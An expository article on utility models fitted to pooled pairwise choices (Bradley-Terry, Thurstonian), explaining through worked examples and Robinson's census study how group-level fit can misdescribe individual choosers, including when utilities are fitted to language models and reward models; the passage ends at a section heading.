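# Group-level and individual-level fit in preference models, and the ecological fallacy

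## Utility models, pooled choices and the ecological fallacy

A utility model gives each option a number and predicts choices from the differences between the numbers. Psychologists and economists fit such models to people's choices, and AI researchers now fit them to language models' answers. The data usually pool choices from many people, or many answers that one language model gave under varying conditions. When a utility model fits the pool well, it predicts the pooled choice frequency, which is the share of all recorded answers that pick one option over another. It may still misdescribe every chooser in the pool. A chooser is any unit that someone credits with a preference, such as a person or a language model. The ecological fallacy is inferring something about individuals from a pattern that holds only for their group.

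Suppose a café asks its 60 regular customers to choose between coffee, tea and juice, two drinks at a time. Each customer has a fixed order of preference and always follows it. Of these customers, 36 pick coffee over tea, 45 pick coffee over juice and 40 pick tea over juice. A simple model reproduces these figures exactly. It gives coffee 3 points, tea 2 and juice 1, and predicts that each drink's share of the choices in a pair equals its share of the pair's points. The predicted shares are 3/5, 3/4 and 2/3.

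The model is wrong about each of the 60 customers. It predicts that a customer will pick tea over coffee two times in five, but no customer chooses tea at that rate. Only 20 even rank the drinks in the model's order.

| Customer's fixed order | Customers | Choices the model gets right, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, juice | 20 | 3 |
| Coffee, juice, tea | 10 | 2 |
| Tea, coffee, juice | 15 | 2 |
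| Tea, juice, coffee | 5 | 1 |
| Juice, coffee, tea | 6 | 1 |
| Juice, tea, coffee | 4 | 0 |

Pooled answers can vary for two reasons. Within-chooser noise occurs when one chooser answers the same question differently on different occasions. Between-chooser variation occurs when preferences differ stably from one chooser to another. The café's data set has only between-chooser variation. It is a mixture, meaning it combines choosers with different preferences.

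### The two formulas

Each of the café's questions is a paired comparison: two options, one of which the chooser must pick. The points scheme is the Bradley-Terry model, the most common utility model for such data. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. The points are what statisticians call strengths. Taking their logarithms gives the utilities u, and the formula becomes

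P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the utility difference. Coffee's utility is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and tea's is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The difference is 0.41, and the formula turns it into a probability of 0.60. Adding 10 to every utility would change no prediction, because the formula uses only differences.

A good Bradley-Terry fit is a finding about the pool, since most tables of frequencies would not allow one. With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, but the model has only n−1 free parameters. For 500 options, that is 499 parameters to fit 124,750 frequencies. The model also requires odds to multiply along a chain. In the café, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for coffee over tea and 2 to 1 for tea over juice, so the odds for coffee over juice must be 3 to 1, and they are. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points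 out that no set of utilities can reproduce a rock-paper-scissors pattern, in which each option beats one rival and loses to the other.

The Thurstonian model starts from a different picture. Each option's utility is a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ², and the chooser picks whichever option has the higher draw at that moment. If the draws are independent, then

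P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. Suppose coffee's mean lies 0.5 above tea's, and the variances are 1 for coffee and 3 for tea. The fraction is 0.5/2 = 0.25, and Φ(0.25) is about 0.60. Shrink both variances to 0.5 and the same gap in means yields Φ(0.5), or 0.69. The variances matter as much as the means, then, and it is tempting to read them as a measure of how undecided the chooser is.

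That reading was natural for Thurstone, who invented the model with one person in mind. He wrote in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that the law applies fundamentally to a single observer who compares each pair many times and does not always give the same answer. He treated a group of judges who each compare a pair once as a separate case, which he said requires the further assumption that the values different people see in a specimen are also normally distributed. He thought this assumption safe as long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. The formula is the same in both cases, so σ² can represent either variation in one person's judgments or disagreement among people.

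The choice between the logistic and normal curves matters much less than this ambiguity. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits.

### What a good fit measures

Researchers judge fit in several ways, and a model can look excellent by one measure and mediocre by another.

The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the recorded answers, and the usual fitting method picks the utilities that maximize it. For coffee against tea, a prediction of 0.6 gives the highest likelihood, 0.6³⁶ × 0.4²⁴. The calculation uses only the tallies, 36 and 24, so sixty people with fixed tastes can produce the same likelihood as one person who wavered through 60 questions. Reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them, are also fitted to pooled data. Developers' standard practice is to combine the ratings of many annotators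 into one likelihood, and *PEBS* (2026) points out that this ignores which annotator gave each rating. Some annotators use more of a 0–100 rating scale than others, and a reward model fitted to all of them together matches an average rater who corresponds to no individual annotator.

A second measure is the error in predicted frequencies, which is the average gap between the share the model predicts and the share in the pool. The café model has an error of zero.

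Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons left out of the fitting whose outcome the fitted model predicts correctly. It depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is the majority's choice for a pair, the café model is right on all three pairs and scores 100%. If it is one customer's answer, the same model, on the same data, is right on 121 of 180 answers, or 67%. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of language models and used the first kind of outcome. They reduced each pair's answer frequencies to a single winner before computing accuracy. This is a sensible way to check whether one ordering fits the pooled frequencies, but it counts a pair that splits 51 to 49 the same as a unanimous one.

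### Leaving out pairs and leaving out choosers

It also matters which comparisons the researcher leaves out. Suppose the café's owner fits the model without any answers on coffee against juice. The other two pairs give odds of 1.5 and 2, so the model predicts odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, for the missing pair. The true share is also 75%, or 45 out of 60. The prediction is exactly right, but all the answers come from the same 60 people, so the test shows that the model can predict the same pool's answers to a new question.

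To test how well the model predicts a new customer's choices, the owner has to remove all of one person's answers, fit the model to the other 59 people's, predict that person's choices, and repeat for everyone. The right-hand column of the table gives the results. The average is still 67%, but individual scores range from zero to three out of three, so the pooled order predicts some people's choices poorly.

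*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to testing methods, illustrates the same distinction with an example of 30 subjects and 20 short segments of EEG-like (brain-wave) signal from each. If the researcher splits the data by segment, nearly every subject appears in both the training and the test data, so the test measures accuracy on new segments from people already in the training data. Leaving out whole subjects measures accuracy on new people, and in that test accuracy for single subjects ranged from 50% to 95%. Splitting by segment also favors models that can learn individual quirks, because the same quirks recur in the test data. A plain Bradley-Terry model has no parameters for such quirks, so it mainly hides the spread in accuracy between individuals.

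A low score on new choosers is hard to interpret alone, because people who answer at random would also produce one. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) scores each user's held-out comparisons with a model fitted to the whole population, a model fitted to a different user picked at random, and a model fitted to that user's own choices. In the café example, the whole-population model scores 67%, a random other customer's ranking scores 56%, and the customer's own ranking, learned from earlier answers to the same questions, scores 100%. The gap between 67% and 100% is the perfectly regular part of each person's behaviour that the pooled model treats as noise.

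The own-choices score requires several answers from each person, which many data sets lack. Where they exist, a researcher can fit one model per person, as *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) does with Bradley-Terry ratings of language models. *PerSPL* (2026) instead adapts its reward model to each new user on a small set of that user's comparisons, then tests it on others from the same user.

### Robinson's census figures

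The classic demonstration that group patterns can mislead about individuals is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), in which the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 United States census to study foreign birth and illiteracy among people aged ten and over. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.526, so states with a larger share of immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy rates. Across individuals, however, the correlation was +0.118, meaning that immigrants were more likely to be illiterate. In Robinson's counts, 1.304 million of 13.217 million foreign-born people (9.9%) were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born.

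Starmans (2018), in *Expeditie Robinson*, reports that the sociologist Manfred te Grotenhuis found small errors in Robinson's paper in 2011 and reran the study. Robinson had used the wrong state data, and the correct state-level correlation is −0.46. This is weaker than the figure he published, but its sign is still the opposite of the individual-level correlation's.

The signs differ because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population read well. Robinson gave an equation that links the levels, and rearranged it reads

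r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

r is the correlation across all individuals, r_e the correlation across areas and r_w the average correlation among individuals inside an area. The two η terms measure how strongly each trait clusters by area. Because r is positive and r_e is negative, r_w must be larger than r, so foreign birth was more strongly correlated with illiteracy inside the areas than in the country as a whole. Robinson also asserted that r_w is never larger than r in practice, which his own example contradicts. Two variables can also correlate strongly across groups but hardly at all across individuals. *Bats, bugs, and babies* (2025), a paper on epidemiological method, gives a made-up table in which the correlation is 0.998 across group averages and −0.072 across individuals.

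Robinson's explanation also applies to choices. A state's percentages are the totals at the edge of a table, and many different tables have the same totals. The café's three frequencies are totals of this kind. Another café could have 31 customers who rank the drinks coffee > tea > juice, 5 who rank them coffee > juice > tea, 9 who rank them tea > coffee > juice and 15 who rank them juice > tea > coffee. Its pooled frequencies would also be 60%, 75% and 67%, so the fitted utilities would be the same. But 15 of its customers rank the drinks in the reverse of the model's order, compared with 4 at the first café.

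The fallacy of division assigns a property of a whole to one of its parts, for example by concluding that a customer drinks a lot of coffee because the café sells a lot of it. The ecological fallacy, in Robinson's sense, assumes that a statistical relationship found across groups also holds for individuals. The textbook chapter *Appendix F* uses "ecological fallacy" for both errors but warns that the second is harder to spot. Claims drawn from utility models often involve the second error, because a fitted utility summarises how a large number of choices relate to one another.

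The other related problem is sampling error, which, unlike the ecological fallacy, can be fixed with more data. Robinson had a full census, so a larger sample could not have brought his two correlations closer together. If the café's owner asked each customer the same questions a thousand times and pooled the answers, the estimate of 60% would become extremely precise but would still not describe any of the customers.

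A pooled fit is still evidence about individuals, but the order of the options, the size of the gaps between them and the apparent noise may not all carry over. Some inferences are safe. If every chooser gives the same number of answers and 99% of the pooled answers favour x over y, then at most 2% of choosers can pick y half the time or more, since a larger group would by itself produce more than 1% of the pooled answers for y. At a pooled frequency of 60%, the same arithmetic allows up to 80% of choosers to pick y at least half the time. If choosers give unequal numbers of answers, the pool can even reverse an order that everyone shares, a case of Simpson's paradox.

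## Why many different choosers can look like one noisy chooser

The café's three pooled frequencies could also have come from a single customer whose choices varied in those proportions. A slightly larger example allows an exact comparison between one such customer and many consistent ones.

### 105 steady people and one waverer

Suppose 105 people have fixed rankings of three options, A, B and C, and never depart from them.

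| Fixed ranking | People |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 |
| A, C, B | 20 |
| B, A, C | 24 |
| B, C, A | 6 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| C, B, A | 5 |

Of the 105 choosers, 70 prefer A to B, 70 prefer B to C and 84 prefer A to C, so the pooled frequencies are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5. A Bradley-Terry model with strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C reproduces them exactly: 4/(4+2) = 2/3, 2/(2+1) = 2/3 and 4/(4+1) = 4/5.

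A single chooser who behaves as the formula describes picks A over B with probability 2/3, regardless of earlier answers, and chooses within the other pairs with fixed probabilities too. Over thousands of questions, the frequencies settle at 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5. A researcher who has only these frequencies cannot tell whether they came from one noisy chooser or many different ones.

The noisy chooser sometimes contradicts itself or gives answers that form a cycle, though, and none of the 105 people ever does. If someone asks the noisy chooser about A and B twice, the two answers disagree with probability (2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 4/9. If someone asks it about each of the three pairs once, the chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45. The opposite cycle has a chance of 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, which is also 4/45, so the total chance of a cycle is 8/45, or about 18%. The two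 directions are equally likely in every Bradley-Terry model, and Hamilton and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the rule that odds multiply along a chain.

We could tell the two cases apart if the data kept each person's answers together. If all 105 people were noisy choosers with these strengths, about 19 would produce a cycle in one pass through the three pairs, and the chance that nobody would is about one in a billion. Pooling removes this evidence because the frequency table shows how many people picked A over B, but not which people.

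Asking just one person the three questions once reveals little, since the noisy chooser avoids a cycle 82% of the time. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, proved that someone who draws a ranking at random before each of the three questions will cycle at most a third of the time, whatever the odds of each ranking. They warned that rare cycles do not prove that people have stable preferences and only occasionally make mistakes.

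### Two readings of random utility

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian models are both random utility models, in which the chooser picks the option with the highest utility and the utilities are random. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) distinguishes an intrapersonal interpretation, in which the randomness is within one chooser, from an interpersonal one, in which it comes from differences between members of a population.

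Thurstone started from a single observer and called the standard deviation in his model the "discriminal dispersion". It is large for an ambiguous specimen, which the same person judges differently on different days. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed his Choice Axiom, which assumes no hidden process behind choice probabilities and requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. Each option then has a fixed strength, and for pairs the rule gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

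Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, described a chooser who has a set of rankings in mind and draws one of them for each comparison. If we write each of the 105 people's rankings on a slip of paper and put the slips in a hat, this noisy chooser draws a slip before every question, answers according to it and puts it back. Each person in the population always answers from the same slip. When a researcher picks a person at random and asks one question, the answer has the same probabilities as the noisy chooser's answer.

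In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), the economist Daniel McFadden stated that one subject who draws a new utility function for each choice is "formally equivalent" to a series of people drawn at random from a population with differing but fixed utilities, each making a single choice. He thought this made Thurstone's model appealing to economists, because every individual could be perfectly rational in the classical sense while the data still looked random. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that the random utility model, as economists usually apply it to aggregate data, "is not an individual decision theory". Its probabilities describe a randomly chosen member of society and need not describe any particular person.

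McFadden's equivalence holds only for a single choice. This is also why it matters for other research whether variable choices are read as coming from many different choosers or from one noisy chooser. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) argues that researchers cannot use variable choices to test expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, without first assuming something about the variation.

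Thurstone himself switched between the readings. For *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he showed 239 undergraduates at the University of Chicago pairs from a list of 21 nationalities and races and asked which of the two they would rather associate with. He kept the group heterogeneous on purpose, to make the test severe. He then fitted the simplest version of his model, which gives every option the same variance. Its predictions for the 210 pairs differed from the pooled frequencies by only 0.03 on average. He also asked about 21 of the pairs twice, and the group's frequencies differed by 0.019 on average between the first and second time. Individual students could have changed their answers far more often than this, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the group's total.

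Thurstone also suggested that the spread of the fitted values could measure tolerance. He reasoned that an "internationally minded" group would give frequencies close to one half, so its scale values would lie close together. But a group made up of two camps with strong, opposite prejudices would also give frequencies close to one half. He suspected such a split in attitudes toward Jews, for whom his model's average error was largest, at 0.06. He noted that 15% of the students were Jewish and that prejudice against Jews was common among the others, and he thought the distribution of attitudes might have two peaks.

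### Why the Bradley-Terry fit is exact

The numbers in the table of 105 people come from a result that connects fixed tastes to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose each person's utility for option x is u(x) + ε. Here u(x) is the logarithm of the option's strength s(x), and ε is a random amount, drawn separately for every person and option from the Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which

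P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t))

The calculation is easiest after a change of variable. Let T(x) = e^(−utility), which is small when utility is large, so that a person's favorite option is the one with the smallest T. From the Gumbel formula, the probability that T(x) exceeds t is e^(−s(x)t). This is the exponential distribution, which also describes the waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate s(x). Choosing between A and B is therefore like a race between two alarm clocks, one ringing at rate 4 and the other at rate 2. The chance that A's rings first is

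∫₀^∞ s(A) e^(−s(A)t) × e^(−s(B)t) dt = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The first factor is the density for A's clock ringing at time t, and the second is the probability that B's clock has not yet rung. The result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

The same race also gives the probability of each full ranking. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so after the first clock rings, the remaining waits for the other two have the same distributions as at the start. A rings first with probability 4/7, and B then rings before C with probability 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 8/21, or 40 people out of 105. The same calculation gives the other five counts.

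The derivation doesn't depend on when the ε's are drawn. It applies both to different people who each draw their ε's once and keep them, and so have fixed rankings, and to one noisy chooser who draws new ε's before every question.

Yellott (1977) gives a proof of this kind in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* and credits the result to Holman and Marley. Block and Marschak had already shown, by a less direct argument, that every model of Luce's type can be derived from some random utility model. So if a Bradley-Terry model exactly fits a table of frequencies, for any number of options, a population with no within-chooser noise could have produced the table. A good fit alone therefore cannot show that individual choosers are noisy.

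One possible objection is that stable tastes have no particular reason to follow a Gumbel distribution. Yellott gave a reason why the random part of a single chooser's utility would follow one. Suppose someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk. The chance of choosing coffee should presumably be the same both times. If it stays the same for any number of copies, and each copy gets its own independent random utility, then the random part must be Gumbel. The argument does not carry over to stable tastes, because a person with a fixed liking for coffee would value all ten cups equally.

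But the population does not need Gumbel tastes to produce the three frequencies, since different mixes of rankings can share the same totals, as the two cafés did. McFadden wrote the three-option problem as a system of equations with six unknowns, one for the share of people holding each ranking. Pairwise data supply three independent frequencies, and the shares must also add up to one, so two of the six remain free. For the frequencies 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, anywhere from 35 to 56 people out of 105 could rank the options A, B, C, and anywhere from 0 to 21 could hold the reverse ranking.

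At one extreme, 56 people rank the options A, B, C, 14 rank them A, C, B, 14 rank them B, A, C and 21 rank them C, B, A. If this group chooses from all three options at once, 70 people take A, 21 take C and 14 take B. In the original group, 60 take A, 30 take B and 15 take C. The pairwise frequencies therefore do not even determine which option comes second in a three-way choice. Similarly, Yellott found that several distributions of independent random utilities give the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs, but only the Gumbel also gives Luce's probabilities for three-way choices.

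Some tables of frequencies cannot come from a population of fixed rankings. Any ranking of three options agrees with at least one, and at most two, of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three pooled frequencies must add up to between 1 and 2. These limits are the triangle inequalities, and *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that for three options they characterize random utility models. In the example the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/5, or about 1.53, which is within the limits. Three frequencies of 3/4 would add up to 2.25, which is too high. Every table with an exact Bradley-Terry fit passes this test, and a single chooser who draws slips from the hat could not fail it either, so the test does not separate the two readings.

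Even if pooled choices fit a random utility model, the individual choosers may not have rankings. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, proved that a population in which nobody maximizes any preference can generate the same choices as a random utility model if and only if the preferences in that model are sufficiently uncorrelated. For example, suppose 50 people always pick A over B, B over C and C over A, and another 50 always do the opposite. Nobody in this group has a ranking, but every pooled frequency is one half, so a Bradley-Terry model with equal strengths fits perfectly.

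### When tastes follow a normal curve

For the Thurstonian model, the two sources of variation can be written into one formula. Suppose each chooser has a stable average utility for every option, and these averages vary between choosers along a normal curve with mean μ(x) and variance B(x). On any one occasion, the chooser's utility also fluctuates around that personal average, along another normal curve with variance W(x). Tastes and fluctuations are independent of each other and across options. The utility that a randomly chosen person assigns to x on one occasion is then

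μ(x) + stable personal deviation + momentary deviation

A sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, and the variances add. The pool therefore follows the Thurstonian model exactly, with fitted variance

σ²(x) = W(x) + B(x)

The choice probabilities depend only on this sum, so we cannot work out the size of each part from pooled answers, however many we collect. The sum is also relative to a unit that the researcher picks, because doubling every mean and quadrupling every variance would leave all the predictions unchanged.

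In the earlier coffee and tea example, the means were 0.5 apart and the variances were 1 and 3, so coffee got 60% of the choices. Three ways of dividing the total variance of 4 give the same pooled 60% but imply very different individual choosers.

| Variance within choosers | Variance between choosers | Pooled frequency, coffee over tea | Chance that one person's two answers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
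| 4 | 0 | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 2 | 60% | 32% |
| 0 | 4 | 60% | 0% |

In the top row, every chooser picks coffee 60% of the time, while in the bottom row, 60% of the choosers always pick it. The middle row, probably the most realistic of the three, describes people who lean one way or the other with varying strength. Tea's larger variance may therefore reflect only disagreement among choosers about tea.

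The assumption that tastes are independent across options does some work here. One kind of dependence is harmless. As Yellott points out, adding the same random amount to all of a chooser's utilities never changes which is highest, so it makes no difference if some people are more enthusiastic about everything. Tastes for particular options can also go together, as when people who like one bicycle like all bicycles. McFadden handles this by giving each option measurable attributes and letting the weight on each attribute vary. The variance for a pair then becomes

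2σ₀² + Σ σ_k² (z_k(x) − z_k(y))²

where z_k(x) is the amount of attribute k that option x has, σ_k² is the variance in the weight on that attribute, and σ₀² is the leftover variance of each option. Choices between a bicycle and a pony depend mostly on the weights, because the two differ so much. Between two bicycles of different colors, the weights nearly cancel and the leftover variance decides. With good data on attributes, a researcher can estimate the two parts separately. The estimates still do not show whether the weights differ from person to person or shift from moment to moment in the same person.

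The Bradley-Terry model has a similar intermediate case, in which each chooser is noisy and the choosers also differ. McFadden and Train (2000) describe a logistic formula with randomly varying coefficients, and note that the variation may come from differences in taste among people who each follow that formula. Such mixtures need not fit a single Bradley-Terry model exactly.

### Whether prediction is enough

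Someone who only wants forecasts may reply that it doesn't matter whether the answers come from many different choosers or one noisy one. If the model predicts that two thirds of the answers will favor A over B, and two thirds do, its utilities work for that purpose in either case.

This is correct for new pairwise answers from the same pool. If we pick one of the 105 people at random and ask one question about A and B, 2/3 is the right probability under either reading, and no better forecast is possible without information about that person.

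Group-level fit is enough for some practical goals. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study language models that offer a user k answers to choose from. They prove that a model can be trained so that, for any competing answer, a randomly chosen user will like one of the k answers at least as much with probability at least k/(k+1). Their proof covers both users with fixed rankings and users who are individually noisy. In the example of 105 people, 90 people, or 6/7 of the group, do not rank C first, so they prefer an offer of A and B to C. A noisy chooser who follows Luce's rule with strengths 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C also prefers the offer with probability 6/7.

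The two readings give different predictions once the researcher has seen some of one person's choices. Suppose the stranger picks B over A. A noisy chooser would still pick B over C with probability 2/3. But in the fixed-ranking population, 30 of the 35 people who prefer B to A also prefer B to C, so the probability is 6/7. If the stranger instead picks A over B and then B over C, a member of the fixed-ranking population is certain to pick A over C, while a noisy chooser would do so with probability 4/5.

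Repeating a question also affects the two cases differently, because repetition averages out noise but not disagreement between people. Psychologists later built tests on this difference. Suppose a researcher asks about A and B nine times and takes the majority answer. For the noisy chooser, the majority favors A with probability 86%, and this approaches 100% with more repetition. Among the 105 people, each person's majority answer stays the same no matter how many times the researcher asks, and it is A for 70 of them, or 67%.

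Forecasts based on pairwise choices can be wrong for the same group of people when the set of options changes. In McFadden's example, people are evenly divided between a pony and a bicycle, and are indifferent between that bicycle and a second one of another color. All three pairwise frequencies are one half, so a Bradley-Terry model gives the options equal strengths. Luce's rule then predicts that each will get a third of the choices when all three are available. But the people who prefer the pony still choose it, so it gets half of the choices and the bicycles get a quarter each.

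A change in the pool can even produce a pattern that no Bradley-Terry model can fit. Suppose the 40 people who rank the options A, B, C move away. If everyone were an identical noisy chooser, losing any 40 people would not change the expected frequencies. With fixed rankings, only 30 of the remaining 65 people prefer A to B, only 30 prefer B to C, and 44 prefer A to C. Everyone who stayed has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences now form a cycle, with B over A, A over C and C over B.

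## How a mixture distorts Bradley-Terry utilities

The café's customers and the 105 people fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, but most mixtures do not. Suppose each chooser follows a Bradley-Terry model, but their utilities differ. Each pooled frequency is then an average of logistic probabilities. A researcher can still fit a single Bradley-Terry model to these averages and get a utility for every option, whether or not those utilities describe any individual chooser.

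### The closest model to the pool

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the procedure returns when no Bradley-Terry model is right. For one pair of options, let p be the pooled frequency and q the frequency that the model predicts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the gap between them:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

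D is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives the utilities that minimize the average of D over all pairs, weighted by how often the researcher asks about each pair. The result is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the pooled frequencies, which mathematicians call a projection of those frequencies onto the Bradley-Terry family.

This average uses only the pooled frequencies and the weights, so it does not distinguish between individual choosers. The weights depend on how often the researcher asks about each pair. Two researchers who study the same people can therefore get different utilities if they ask about the pairs in different proportions.

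More data does not make the model fit the pool. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data about 16 items. They took frequencies that fit a Bradley-Terry model and altered them so that no such model could fit, without changing which model was closest. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the fitted utilities fell from 0.25 to 0.07, so the procedure found the closest model. But that model's predicted frequencies were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the unaltered data.

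### Strong preferences shrink

The effect on a single pair is easiest to see in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), which equal the utility difference in a Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose half the choosers have log-odds of 4 for A over B, so they pick A 98.2% of the time. The other half have log-odds of 0 and pick each option equally often. The pooled frequency of choosing A is 0.741, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. This matches neither group and is well below 2, the average of the two groups' log-odds.

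The pooled log-odds fall below the mean of the two groups' log-odds because the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1. If the enthusiasts' log-odds rose from 4 to 10, the mean would rise from 2 to 5. But the enthusiasts already pick A almost every time, so the pooled frequency would rise only to about 75%, which corresponds to log-odds of ln 3, or about 1.10. As long as the other half is indifferent, the pooled log-odds cannot exceed ln 3, however strongly the enthusiasts prefer A. Pooling barely distorts weak preferences, since the curve is almost straight near one half. With log-odds of 0.4 and 0 in the two groups, the pooled value is 0.198 and the mean is 0.2.

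When log-odds vary between choosers along a normal curve with mean m and variance s², there is a convenient approximation, which Zeger, Liang and Albert published in 1988:

pooled log-odds ≈ m / √(1 + 0.346 s²)

The number 0.346 is the square of c = 16√3/(15π), the form given in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2015). It comes from approximating the logistic probability for log-odds t by Φ(ct), the chance that a standard normal draw falls below ct. If t varies normally between choosers, with mean m and standard deviation s, the draw minus ct is also normal, with mean −cm and variance 1 + c²s². The chance that this difference is below zero is Φ(cm/√(1 + c²s²)), and converting back to the logistic curve gives the formula.

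| Standard deviation of log-odds between choosers (mean 2) | Pooled log-odds, by the formula | Pooled frequency, A over B | Choosers who lean toward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 88% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.72 | 85% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 79% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 69% | 31% |

Pavlou and colleagues tested the formula on simulated patients at 100 medical centres with different underlying risks. Their model estimated how strongly each predictor affects risk within a centre. When they used those effects unchanged to predict risk for patients at new centres, the predictions were too extreme. Where the centres differed most, the true log-odds rose only 0.79 times as fast as the predicted ones. After they shrank the effects with the formula, the ratio was 0.96, close to the ideal of 1.

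The formula's accuracy depends on the shape of the spread. For the enthusiasts and the indifferent, with a mean and standard deviation of 2, it gives 1.30 instead of the correct 1.05. With a lopsided spread, the pooled value can even have the opposite sign from the mean. Suppose 90 people have log-odds of 1 for A over B, and 10 people have log-odds of −12. The mean is −0.3, which favors B, but people pick A 66% of the time.

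Using the formula to recover the mean from the pooled value requires knowing s, which can't be estimated from pooled answers to one question.

### Options that divide people can lose their place

In a mixture, utility differences shrink more for options that divide people than for options that don't, which can change the order of the options. If every difference shrank by the same factor, the order would stay the same.

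For example, a researcher might compare two options, X and Y, only with a common baseline. Every chooser has log-odds of 1 for X over the baseline. The log-odds for Y over the baseline vary across choosers, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 4. The formula divides Y's mean by √(1 + 0.346 × 16), or 2.56, which gives 0.59 (the exact value is about 0.55). X keeps its value of 1, so the fit ranks X above Y, even though Y has the higher mean and 55% of the choosers prefer Y to X.

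Asking people to choose between X and Y directly does not necessarily fix this. They would pick Y 55% of the time, so the pool would favor Y over X and both over the baseline, which matches the order of the means. But if the researcher asks about all three pairs equally often and fits one model, X still gets a slightly higher utility than Y.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a starker case of the same kind. The true order is A, B, C, and the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C. A wins both of its comparisons about 60% of the time. B loses to A but beats C 88% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. Xing explains the reversal without a mixture, since a single inattentive chooser could easily notice the difference between B and C but have trouble seeing A's advantages. Such a reversal is evidence that the Bradley-Terry model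 is wrong for the data, but the cause could be disagreement between choosers or differences in how hard the pairs are to judge.

### A ranking that nobody holds

Now suppose three groups of equal size have fixed rankings of four options.

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | M | B | C |
| 2 | B | M | C | A |
| 3 | C | M | A | B |

M beats each of the other options in two of the three groups, so its pooled frequency against each is 2/3. When a researcher asks about all pairs equally often, the closest Bradley-Terry model gives M a utility of ln 2 and A, B and C utilities of 0. This model matches M's frequencies exactly, because a difference of ln 2 means odds of 2 to 1.

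The fitted utilities don't correctly describe any of the choosers. M ranks first in the fit but is nobody's favorite. The fit gives A, B and C equal utility, but nobody is indifferent between any two of them. A researcher who used the utilities to predict a randomly chosen person's favorite would always predict M and be wrong.

The tie also hides a majority cycle. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of utilities can reproduce this, and the best fit to equally weighted pairs predicts 50% for all three. Because odds multiply along a chain in Bradley-Terry, the log-odds around every cycle must add up to zero, as Xing notes. Here they add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. The fit drops this circular part of the pattern and keeps only what a single scale can represent.

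The choice of questions can make this hidden cycle look like a clear ranking. Suppose the researcher drops M and asks only about A against B and B against C. The fit gives A a utility ln 2 above B's and B a utility ln 2 above C's, which reproduces both frequencies exactly. But it predicts that people will pick A over C 80% of the time, when they actually do so 33% of the time. If the researcher instead asks only about B against C and A against C, the same procedure applied to the same people gives the order B, C, A.

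Xing looked for circular preferences in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The circular part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and it produced 4.2% or more in fewer than 1% of simulations. A single scale is therefore unlikely to have generated the votes, but the best-fitting one lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, about a twelfth of the 0.041 bits lost in the four-option example.

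Xing notes that the votes pool many people and many prompts, so the circular part may come from combining them. A smaller circular part would not have shown that voters agree, since the votes of the 105 people with six different rankings had no circular part.

### The fit orders options by their wins

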